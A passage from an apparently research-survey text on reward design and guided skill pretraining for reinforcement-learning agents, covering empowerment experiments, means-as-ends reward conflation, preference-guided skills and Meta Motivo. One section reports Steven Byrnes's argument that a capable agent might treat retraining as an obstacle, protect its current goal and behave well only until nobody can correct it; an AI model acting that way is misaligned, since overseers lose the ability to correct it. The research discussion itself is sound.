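*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied a related harm in small grid worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The assistant trained to maximise the user's empowerment instead of its own. The researchers measured the user's empowerment as the mutual information between the user's next three actions and the state that followed. It is zero if somebody blocks the user's way so that every action leads to the same place.

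The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if the trained assistant left them with less empowerment than an assistant acting at random did. They tested 100 random layouts for each of four levels of ability and compared the empowerment objective with one in which the assistant inferred the user's goal and helped with it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

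| What the assistant could do | Maximise the user's empowerment | Infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes stopped and stayed on the bystander's goal. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because freeing the bystander did not help the user. Assistants that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander repeatedly. Yang and colleagues suggest that the bystander's movements added noise to the estimate of what the user wanted. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander moved at random, so freezing them helped less.

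The other objective did at least as much harm as empowerment in every row, so these results are a poor argument against empowerment in particular. Leaving out the bystander, which both objectives do, seems to matter more. An agent that sought its own empowerment would leave out the user as well, but Yang and colleagues did not test one. They also tried rewarding the assistant for the bystander's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the original objective had reduced it, and had no significant effect in the rest. It also reduced the user's reward.

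### Means mistaken for ends

A reward can fail even when it favours an intermediate step that the user wants the agent to take. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse an environment with three states. We can picture them as a robot waiting for ingredients, cooking, and serving dinner. Waiting earns 0 points and ends with probability p at each step. Cooking loses 1 point per step, and serving earns M points, after which the robot has to wait again.

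With p = 0.01 and M = 20, a robot that cooks for one step and then serves earns 19 points per cycle of 102 steps on average, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose somebody sets the reward for cooking to 0.2 points, because cooking leads to dinner. Cooking forever then earns 0.2 per step, which is more than the 0.198 per step the robot would get from serving (20.2 points every 102 steps). The robot therefore never serves dinner, and by the owner's real reward it loses a point at every step, the worst possible result.

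Marklund and colleagues describe the error as a mixture of reward and value:

proxy reward = (1 − κ) r(s) + κ V(s).

Here V(s) is the future reward the best policy can expect from state s, relative to its long-run average, and κ is the degree of conflation, from 0 to 1. Cooking has a reward of −1, but its value is 18.6 higher than that of waiting because dinner comes next. The robot gets stuck when κ exceeds about 6%. This threshold is roughly 1/M + p, so it shrinks as dinners become more valuable and rarer. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed κ above 0 leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and p small enough.

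This kind of reward can come from ordinary human feedback. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour and a program fits a reward to their choices, on the assumption that people judge only what happens in the clip. But someone may prefer a clip of cooking because dinner will follow. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, unlimited data make the fitted reward equal to the value, apart from a constant. They cite an earlier experiment with the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung.

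Slight conflation causes serious failure only in some tasks. The failure in the example depends on two features: the agent can't return to the rewarding state often, and it can stay, with little penalty, in a state that is valuable only because of what comes next. If the agent could eat dinner again without waiting, a small bonus for cooking would do little harm. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem for complex environments to future work. Designers can also give the agent a bonus for progress and take it back when the agent moves back, so that standing still earns nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which policies are best.

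In all these cases the reward was faulty, but Langosco and colleagues found a similar result with a correct reward. Their agent collected keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening them. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying.

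Self-generated tasks could have a similar effect. Many of them reward an agent for reaching a place or picking something up, but users later want the agent to do these things only as a step towards another goal.

### Does it help to learn about the world first?

Some researchers expect pretraining to make alignment easier. An agent trained from scratch has to use the same reward to learn both what a coin is and whether to pursue it, so it may adopt moving right as its goal before it can reliably recognise a coin. A pretrained agent may already distinguish cups from kitchens, and a language model has been trained on a lot of text about what people mean when they ask for a cup. The user's reward then only has to select a concept the agent already has.

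In the calculation with the two routines, this changes the head start. If pretraining made "go to the cups" nine times as likely as "go to the kitchen", the robot would follow the cups 90% of the time even if adaptation never separated the two. But having the right concept does not guarantee that the agent will favour it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. The agent could see both colour and shape, but its reward had never distinguished between them.

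The opposing view is that early goals can survive later training or distort it. Evidence that language models drift back towards their pretrained behaviour gives this some support, although a pattern of behaviour is not necessarily a goal. Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align reinforcement-learning agents, describes how an agent could protect its existing goal. People often refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would be rewarding if they took it, but they decide by their present values, so they never experience the reward that could change those values.

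A household robot that came to value open doors might likewise reject any plan that involved shutting itself in the storeroom, even if its owner would have rewarded the work there. This resembles the earlier search problem, in which a goal the agent never tries brings no reward to learn from. Byrnes accepts that an agent that keeps learning will normally correct its mistakes as it makes them, but he sees the danger in actions that can't be undone and in situations the agent deliberately avoids.

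He also doubts that the good behaviour of language models tells us much about agents that learn mainly from reward. A model trained to predict human text learns to produce similar text, so it picks up many human habits without being rewarded for them. A control agent that watches people learns what they do, but this gives it no reason to act the same way. The case for pretraining first is therefore stronger for pretraining on human text than for a month alone in an empty house.

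### Can the user keep adjusting the reward?

In 2025, the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed letting users guide the reward while the agent learns from its own experience. The reward would come from measurable signals in the world, such as a user's fitness or a company's profits, and the user's feedback would determine which signals count and how much. If an owner disliked what her robot was doing, she could say so, and the system would change the reward without a programmer having to rewrite it.

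This approach would help with many of the failures above. If the robot kept cooking and never served dinner, the owner's complaints could reduce the reward for cooking. The approach also suits reward-free pretraining, because the user does not have to state her whole reward in advance.

Byrnes objects that feedback can only choose among the rewards the system can express. In his reading of the proposal, the user's feedback might set the weights on a hundred signals. A better way of choosing the weights does not solve the problem if a sufficiently capable agent would do something terrible in pursuit of every possible combination. An agent that maximised fitness measurements, for example, might force its user to exercise. The household robot whose features omitted nearness to people had a milder version of this problem, since no choice of weights could make it keep its distance.

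Byrnes also argues that correction by feedback stops working if the agent can foresee it. With today's agents, developers can usually notice bad behaviour, change the reward and train again. An agent that could plan well enough might treat retraining as an obstacle to its current goal and behave well only until nobody could correct it. The experiments above can neither confirm nor refute this argument, because it concerns much more capable agents. Byrnes thinks a reward function that avoids the problem probably exists, but says he does not know of one.

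## Can pretraining be steered towards users' goals before their rewards are known?

Developers can steer pretraining before they know what any particular user will ask for by giving the agent information about what people in general prefer or do. This guidance helps with the goals the developers foresaw. It can make other goals harder to reach, but that loss is small where unguided pretraining teaches almost nothing useful.

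### How diversity goes wrong

METRA rewards an agent for the distance it travels on a learned map, regardless of how its body moves, so a simulated cheetah can earn the reward by rolling. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) found that a cheetah trained with METRA from camera images learned to roll in every direction and flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. These skills are diverse, but they could damage a real robot.

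Agents with other bodies learn skills that are harmless but useless. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained METRA on a humanoid that sensed its body through 358 numbers. It fell over and lay still in different positions. This satisfied METRA's objective because many such positions are distinguishable.

Park and colleagues used METRA to teach a humanoid to move around. The humanoid saw a coloured floor, and its map had only two dimensions. This setup may have favoured moving from place to place. Tirinzoni and colleagues tested this explanation by letting the map depend only on the velocity of the humanoid's pelvis, and the humanoid then learned skills that moved it in different directions. A designer may therefore guide an agent's practice unintentionally by choosing its sensors.

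### Asking people to compare behaviour

A person who can't list every bad way to cross a room can usually say which of two clips she prefers. A program then looks for a reward r̂ that explains her choices, using the Bradley–Terry model:

P(she prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over the steps of each clip. If R₁ exceeds R₂ by 2, the model predicts an 88% chance that she will choose clip 1. Training adjusts r̂ to make her recorded choices as probable as possible. For the household robot, the fitted reward might be higher for driving around the dog than for driving into it, whatever the errand.

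Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023), in *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, use the fitted reward to decide where the agent should learn diverse skills. They scale r̂ between 0 and 1, keep the states where it is at least a threshold β, and teach the agent skills that reach different parts of this preferred region. In a simulated room where the top right corner was preferred, all the skills went to that corner. This test assumed that the agent had already explored the whole room and that the true reward was known. In a more realistic test, an agent that had to explore and learn the preferences still collected more of the preferred reward than agents using two other exploration methods.

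A simulated cheetah also learned to run backwards at various speeds when the method compared states by the features inside the preference model. It learned no relevant skills when the method compared raw sensor readings. The speeds varied most when the threshold β was 0.5. A higher threshold favoured skills that covered long distances but made them more alike. A program gave all the preferences, and the paper does not report how many comparisons it made.

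A preferred region restricts where a skill ends up, but not how it gets there. A robot could learn to reach an approved place by driving over the dog's bed. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, therefore apply the preferences at every step:

reward = α r̂(s, a) + (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

The second term rewards distance travelled on a learned map, much as METRA does, and α sets the weight of the preferences. Suppose driving over the dog's bed gets the robot 2 units farther in an episode, but the preference model scores this −6. With α = 0.2, the penalty is 1.2, so the robot drives over the bed. With α = 0.5, the penalty is 3, so it goes around.

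The main tests took place in a round room with four hazardous areas. In each of ten sessions, a program compared 128 pairs of clips, favouring clips in which the agent travelled far and avoided the hazards. The agent then had to use its learned skills to reach random goals outside the hazardous areas, with no further information about safety.

| Pretraining | Goals reached | Average safety cost |
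|---|---|---|
| Diversity only | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Diversity and preferences together | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preferences first, then diversity | 68.9% | 3.9 |

Combining the two rewards reduced the safety cost by 44% and success by only one percentage point. The agent that put preferences first was even safer, but its skills covered much less of the room. Every goal was outside the hazardous areas, so the test didn't measure how well the agents would serve a user whose goal is inside one.

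With only 40 comparisons, the skills were about as poorly aligned as with no guidance. To test human judgements, the researchers spent an hour labelling 1,400 comparisons themselves and fitted a reward to their answers. Training then used this reward in place of a person, and the results were similar to those with the program's original rule. An hour is not long, but the clips were simple pictures of paths through a room, and judging how a humanoid moves would probably take longer.

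Preferences can also make skills more diverse in the ways that matter to users. In another test, the program preferred clips in which a robot moved a box far from its starting position. All five robots tested then learned to push the box to more places than they did when trained for diversity alone. But preferences fitted to short clips have the weakness described in the previous section, because people may favour a clip for what it leads to.

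### Scores from existing models

A developer can ask an existing AI model for judgements instead of a person. In the method by Yang and colleagues, called FoG, these judgements become a score that multiplies METRA's reward:

reward = f(s′) × (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z.

The score f(s′) is 1 if the new state is desirable and usually 0 if it isn't. A cheetah that moves while upside down therefore gets no reward for that movement.

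When the agent senses its body directly, a language model writes the scoring function as a short program. For the cheetah, the program checked whether a body angle exceeded 90 degrees. When the agent receives images, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, measures whether each image is closer to a description of standing normally or of flipping over. With this guidance, the image-based cheetah flipped less than with any of the six methods Yang and colleagues compared, and it covered about as much ground as with METRA. A controller that used the cheetah's skills to reach new positions also learned faster at first.

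This approach can convey preferences that are hard to write as a formula. Yang and colleagues asked for "twisted" postures from a humanoid, and ten people comparing videos judged the guided agent more twisted 90% of the time. However, an agent trained on the model's scores alone mostly learned to hold still, because the scores were too noisy to be the whole reward.

When Yang and colleagues reversed some of the scores at random, the cheetah flipped more often, but its coverage stayed at 29 by their measure. Even when they reversed half the scores, so that the scores carried no information, coverage fell only to 26.7. A developer who monitored only coverage would therefore hardly notice that the guidance had failed.

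Systematic errors are harder to detect. An earlier method, DoDont, learns its score from videos of good and bad behaviour. In Yang and colleagues' test, its classifier reached 97% accuracy on eight videos, but it distinguished good from bad by the colour of the floor instead of the cheetah's posture. It then gave high scores to some bad behaviour it had not seen, and the cheetah flipped in more than 35% of episodes. The classifier made the same kind of mistake as the agent that ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. The original DoDont experiments avoided this problem by using a plain floor and letting the agent sense its body directly.

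Accurate scores can still be too restrictive. When a four-legged robot earned no reward for flipped states, it stayed near its starting point and still flipped in just under 20% of episodes. When flipped states earned a tenth of the usual reward, it explored much more widely and stopped flipping. Yang and colleagues also trained the cheetah to stay upright and avoid the right side of its track, but it learned only to stay upright. Combining several requirements in one score can leave so few rewarded states that the agent ignores some requirements or stops moving.

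### Recordings of human movement

Recordings of people can guide an agent without anyone judging its behaviour. Tirinzoni and colleagues used 8,902 recorded motions, about 29 hours in total, to train a simulated humanoid called Meta Motivo. The recordings include walking, dancing and household activities. They contain body positions, but not rewards or the motor commands that would reproduce the movements.

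Meta Motivo uses forward-backward representations, in which F(s, a, z)·z estimates how well an action serves the practice task with code z. To find a code for a recording, the method averages the features B(s) over its states. A discriminator then learns to tell pairs of states and codes in the recordings from those the agent produces. The policy maximises

F(s, a, z)·z + α Q(s, a, z),

where Q predicts how closely the agent's future states will resemble human movement for that code. The first term pursues the practice task, and the second keeps the agent close to the recordings. Performance fell without the first term, so Meta Motivo does more than imitate.

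The next table compares guided agents with agents that had no recordings. The unguided agents were trained with METRA for the humanoid and with forward-backward training for the other two bodies.

| Test | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, average return on 45 rewards | 6.4 | 151.7 |
| Two-legged walker, share of an expert's return on 42 tasks | 19% | 71% |
| Ant, success in a medium maze | 0% | 90% |
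| Ant, success in a large maze | 0% | 53% |

The humanoid's return was low partly because METRA was not designed to turn a reward into a policy in the way this test required. But the humanoid also failed to reach any target pose or follow any recorded motion, so METRA had not taught it useful skills.

The walker's result may make guidance look more valuable than it is. The unguided walker had to explore with its own poorly trained policies, but forward-backward training reached 52% without guidance when it used data from a novelty-seeking agent. The guided walker's recordings also came from agents trained on the same kinds of tasks as the test tasks (running, spinning and crawling), so its designers had anticipated the users' goals unusually well.

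Human recordings can also fill in what a user leaves out of a reward, such as a wish for human-like movement. One test reward asked only for high speed, without specifying a direction or a way of moving. Meta Motivo ran forwards in a human-like way, probably because most of the recorded running was forwards. Across the 45 rewards, 50 people compared Meta Motivo with agents trained separately for each task. They judged Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of comparisons and less human-like in 4%. They judged both about equally successful, although the separately trained agents earned more reward.

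Meta Motivo senses only its own body, so it cannot find its way around a house or handle objects. *OMG* (2026) describes a successor, BFM-Zero, that uses the same kind of representation to let humanoid robots follow motions and reach goals, but notes that such models mostly stay close to low-level movement. *OMG* itself adds an earlier step that turns language, audio or human movement into motions for a robot to follow. A user's request then passes through two learned systems, either of which could misinterpret it.

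### Giving the robot a purpose

A robot that moves well may still set itself unsuitable goals. *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) proposes that designers' and users' purposes should govern the goals a robot practises. Its framework separates what people want, what the robot represents internally, and the domain it works in.

A purpose is general, and a user's goal is the form it takes in a particular domain. "Keep the cups clean" might mean loading the dishwasher in one house and washing up by hand in another. A desire is the robot's internal version of a purpose, a technical term that does not imply feelings. Desires drive what the robot learns, including its goals, skills and predictions about the world. A desire is aligned with a purpose if both correspond to the same goal state in every domain. The paper calls this triangular alignment.

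By this definition, the robot that drove to the kitchen instead of to the cups had a misaligned desire. A developer who had tested it only with every cup in the kitchen could not have known about the misalignment.

Someone also has to give the robot a way to acquire its desires. The framework allows designers to build in "needs", which are purposes fixed in advance, or to build a criterion into the learning process. The robot can then choose its own practice tasks, but its designers still determine what makes a task worth practising. Preference models, scores and recordings could supply this criterion, and their errors would carry over to the desires.

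### Choosing what a language model reads

Developers can steer a language model's pretraining by changing the text it learns from. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models useful assistants weakened these effects but did not remove them.

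This persistence fits the earlier evidence that language models tend to drift back towards behaviour learned in pretraining. If developers put the behaviour they want into the pretraining text, that tendency could help preserve it. But a model that chooses well in a written test may behave differently when it acts over many steps, and larger models may respond differently to the same documents.

Developers can also remove text from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out biology text that could help someone build a weapon. The resulting models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

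This filtering makes some requests harder to fulfil by design. It also affects researchers with a legitimate reason to ask about the removed biology, unless they can provide the information themselves.

### What does guidance cost?

Guidance shifts the agent's search towards the goals that developers expect. The agent should then learn to reach those goals faster and other goals more slowly, as with the square-root rule.

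Meta Motivo's results fit the expected pattern. The table gives its performance as a share of what agents trained separately for each task achieved. It also includes a planner that received the user's reward and searched for good actions in an exact copy of the simulator.

| Tasks | Meta Motivo | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 89% | 82% |
| Walking and running | 87% | 102% |
| Crouching, sitting, lying and splits | 71% | 88% |
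| Crawling | 48% | 54% |
| Rotating | 40% | 85% |
| Jumping | 38% | 74% |
| Handstand | 16% | 1% |

Tirinzoni and colleagues acknowledge that the model struggles with tasks very different from the recordings, including many movements on the ground. However, they do not report how often each kind of movement appeared in the recordings, and some movements may be harder to learn. The table also does not show that guidance made jumping or handstands worse. The unguided humanoid lay on the floor, so it probably couldn't do them either.

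The drawback is clearer in simple environments, where unguided practice already works. In the round room, putting preferences first reduced the share of goals reached from 99.5% to 68.9%, even though all the goals were in safe areas. The four-legged robot that explored too little also lost skills its user might have wanted. The trade-off therefore depends on how much the agent would have learned without guidance. An agent that would have covered the whole room can lose much more than one that would have lain on the floor.

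A little unguided practice can help users with unusual goals. Suppose guidance leads the household robot to search only ten approved places out of 100, each equally often. It finds a goal in an approved place in 10 episodes on average, but never finds a goal elsewhere. If it instead searches the whole house at random in one episode out of five, a goal in an approved place takes about 12 episodes on average and a goal elsewhere takes 500.

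Meta Motivo's training includes something similar. Some of its practice tasks come from recordings, some from states the agent has reached, and the rest are drawn uniformly from all codes. However, uniformly drawn tasks made almost all methods worse in the earlier experiments on behavioural task sampling.

Unguided practice is also a poor safeguard if the guidance was meant to keep the robot away from something dangerous. A robot that searches the whole house at random in a fifth of its episodes will sometimes search the medicine cabinet. Developers therefore need to distinguish places users rarely ask for from places the robot should not enter, since a low preference score can mean either.

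### Whose preferences guide the agent?

The people who guide these agents are rarely their future users. In most of the preference experiments, a program supplied the preferences by following a rule the researchers had written, and in the one test with human judgements, the researchers made them. Yang and colleagues wrote the descriptions of good and bad behaviour for FoG, and models trained on other people's text and images interpreted them. Meta Motivo's guidance came from the people recorded in motion-capture suits.

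Collecting comparisons from more people doesn't resolve disagreements between them. Suppose 60% of owners prefer a robot that greets visitors at the door and 40% prefer one that stays out of sight. The Bradley–Terry model fits a single reward to all of them, in which greeting is better by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It would fit the same reward to one unsure person whose answers split 60/40. A robot that maximises this reward greets everybody's visitors, including those of the 40% who wanted it to stay out of sight.

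One alternative is to let the user choose how closely the skills follow the preferences. Hussonnois and colleagues did this by training a version of their agent that takes α as an input, using values between 0 and 1. The user can then change α without any new comparisons. At α = 0, the agent behaves much like one that was never guided. It also worked at values between those used in training, but not at values outside that range. Adjusting α helps a user who wants weaker guidance but not one who has different preferences, because it changes only how much weight the preferences get.

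### When a user asks for something else

The agent first has to detect that a request is outside what it has practised. A large regression residual is one sign of this. Meta Motivo's discriminator might provide another, since it estimates how closely a movement resembles the recordings, but Tirinzoni and colleagues did not test it for this purpose.

If the request is acceptable, the agent can use more computation on it. For rotating and jumping, the planner did about twice as well as Meta Motivo. But the planner needed at least 30 minutes to produce ten seconds of movement, while Meta Motivo needed 12 seconds to interpret the reward and act. The planner also relied on an exact simulator, which no household robot has. It failed at handstands, which an agent trained specifically for them could do. For such tasks, the user may have to wait for new training.

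Further training can also undo safety guidance. If the owner rewards speed alone, the household robot may learn to drive over the dog's bed again. A developer can prevent this by keeping the preference reward active during adaptation, but doing so also makes it harder to teach the robot harmless behaviour that the original judges happened to dislike. Asking the owner to compare a few clips of the new behaviour could help distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, provided the clips show the people and animals affected.
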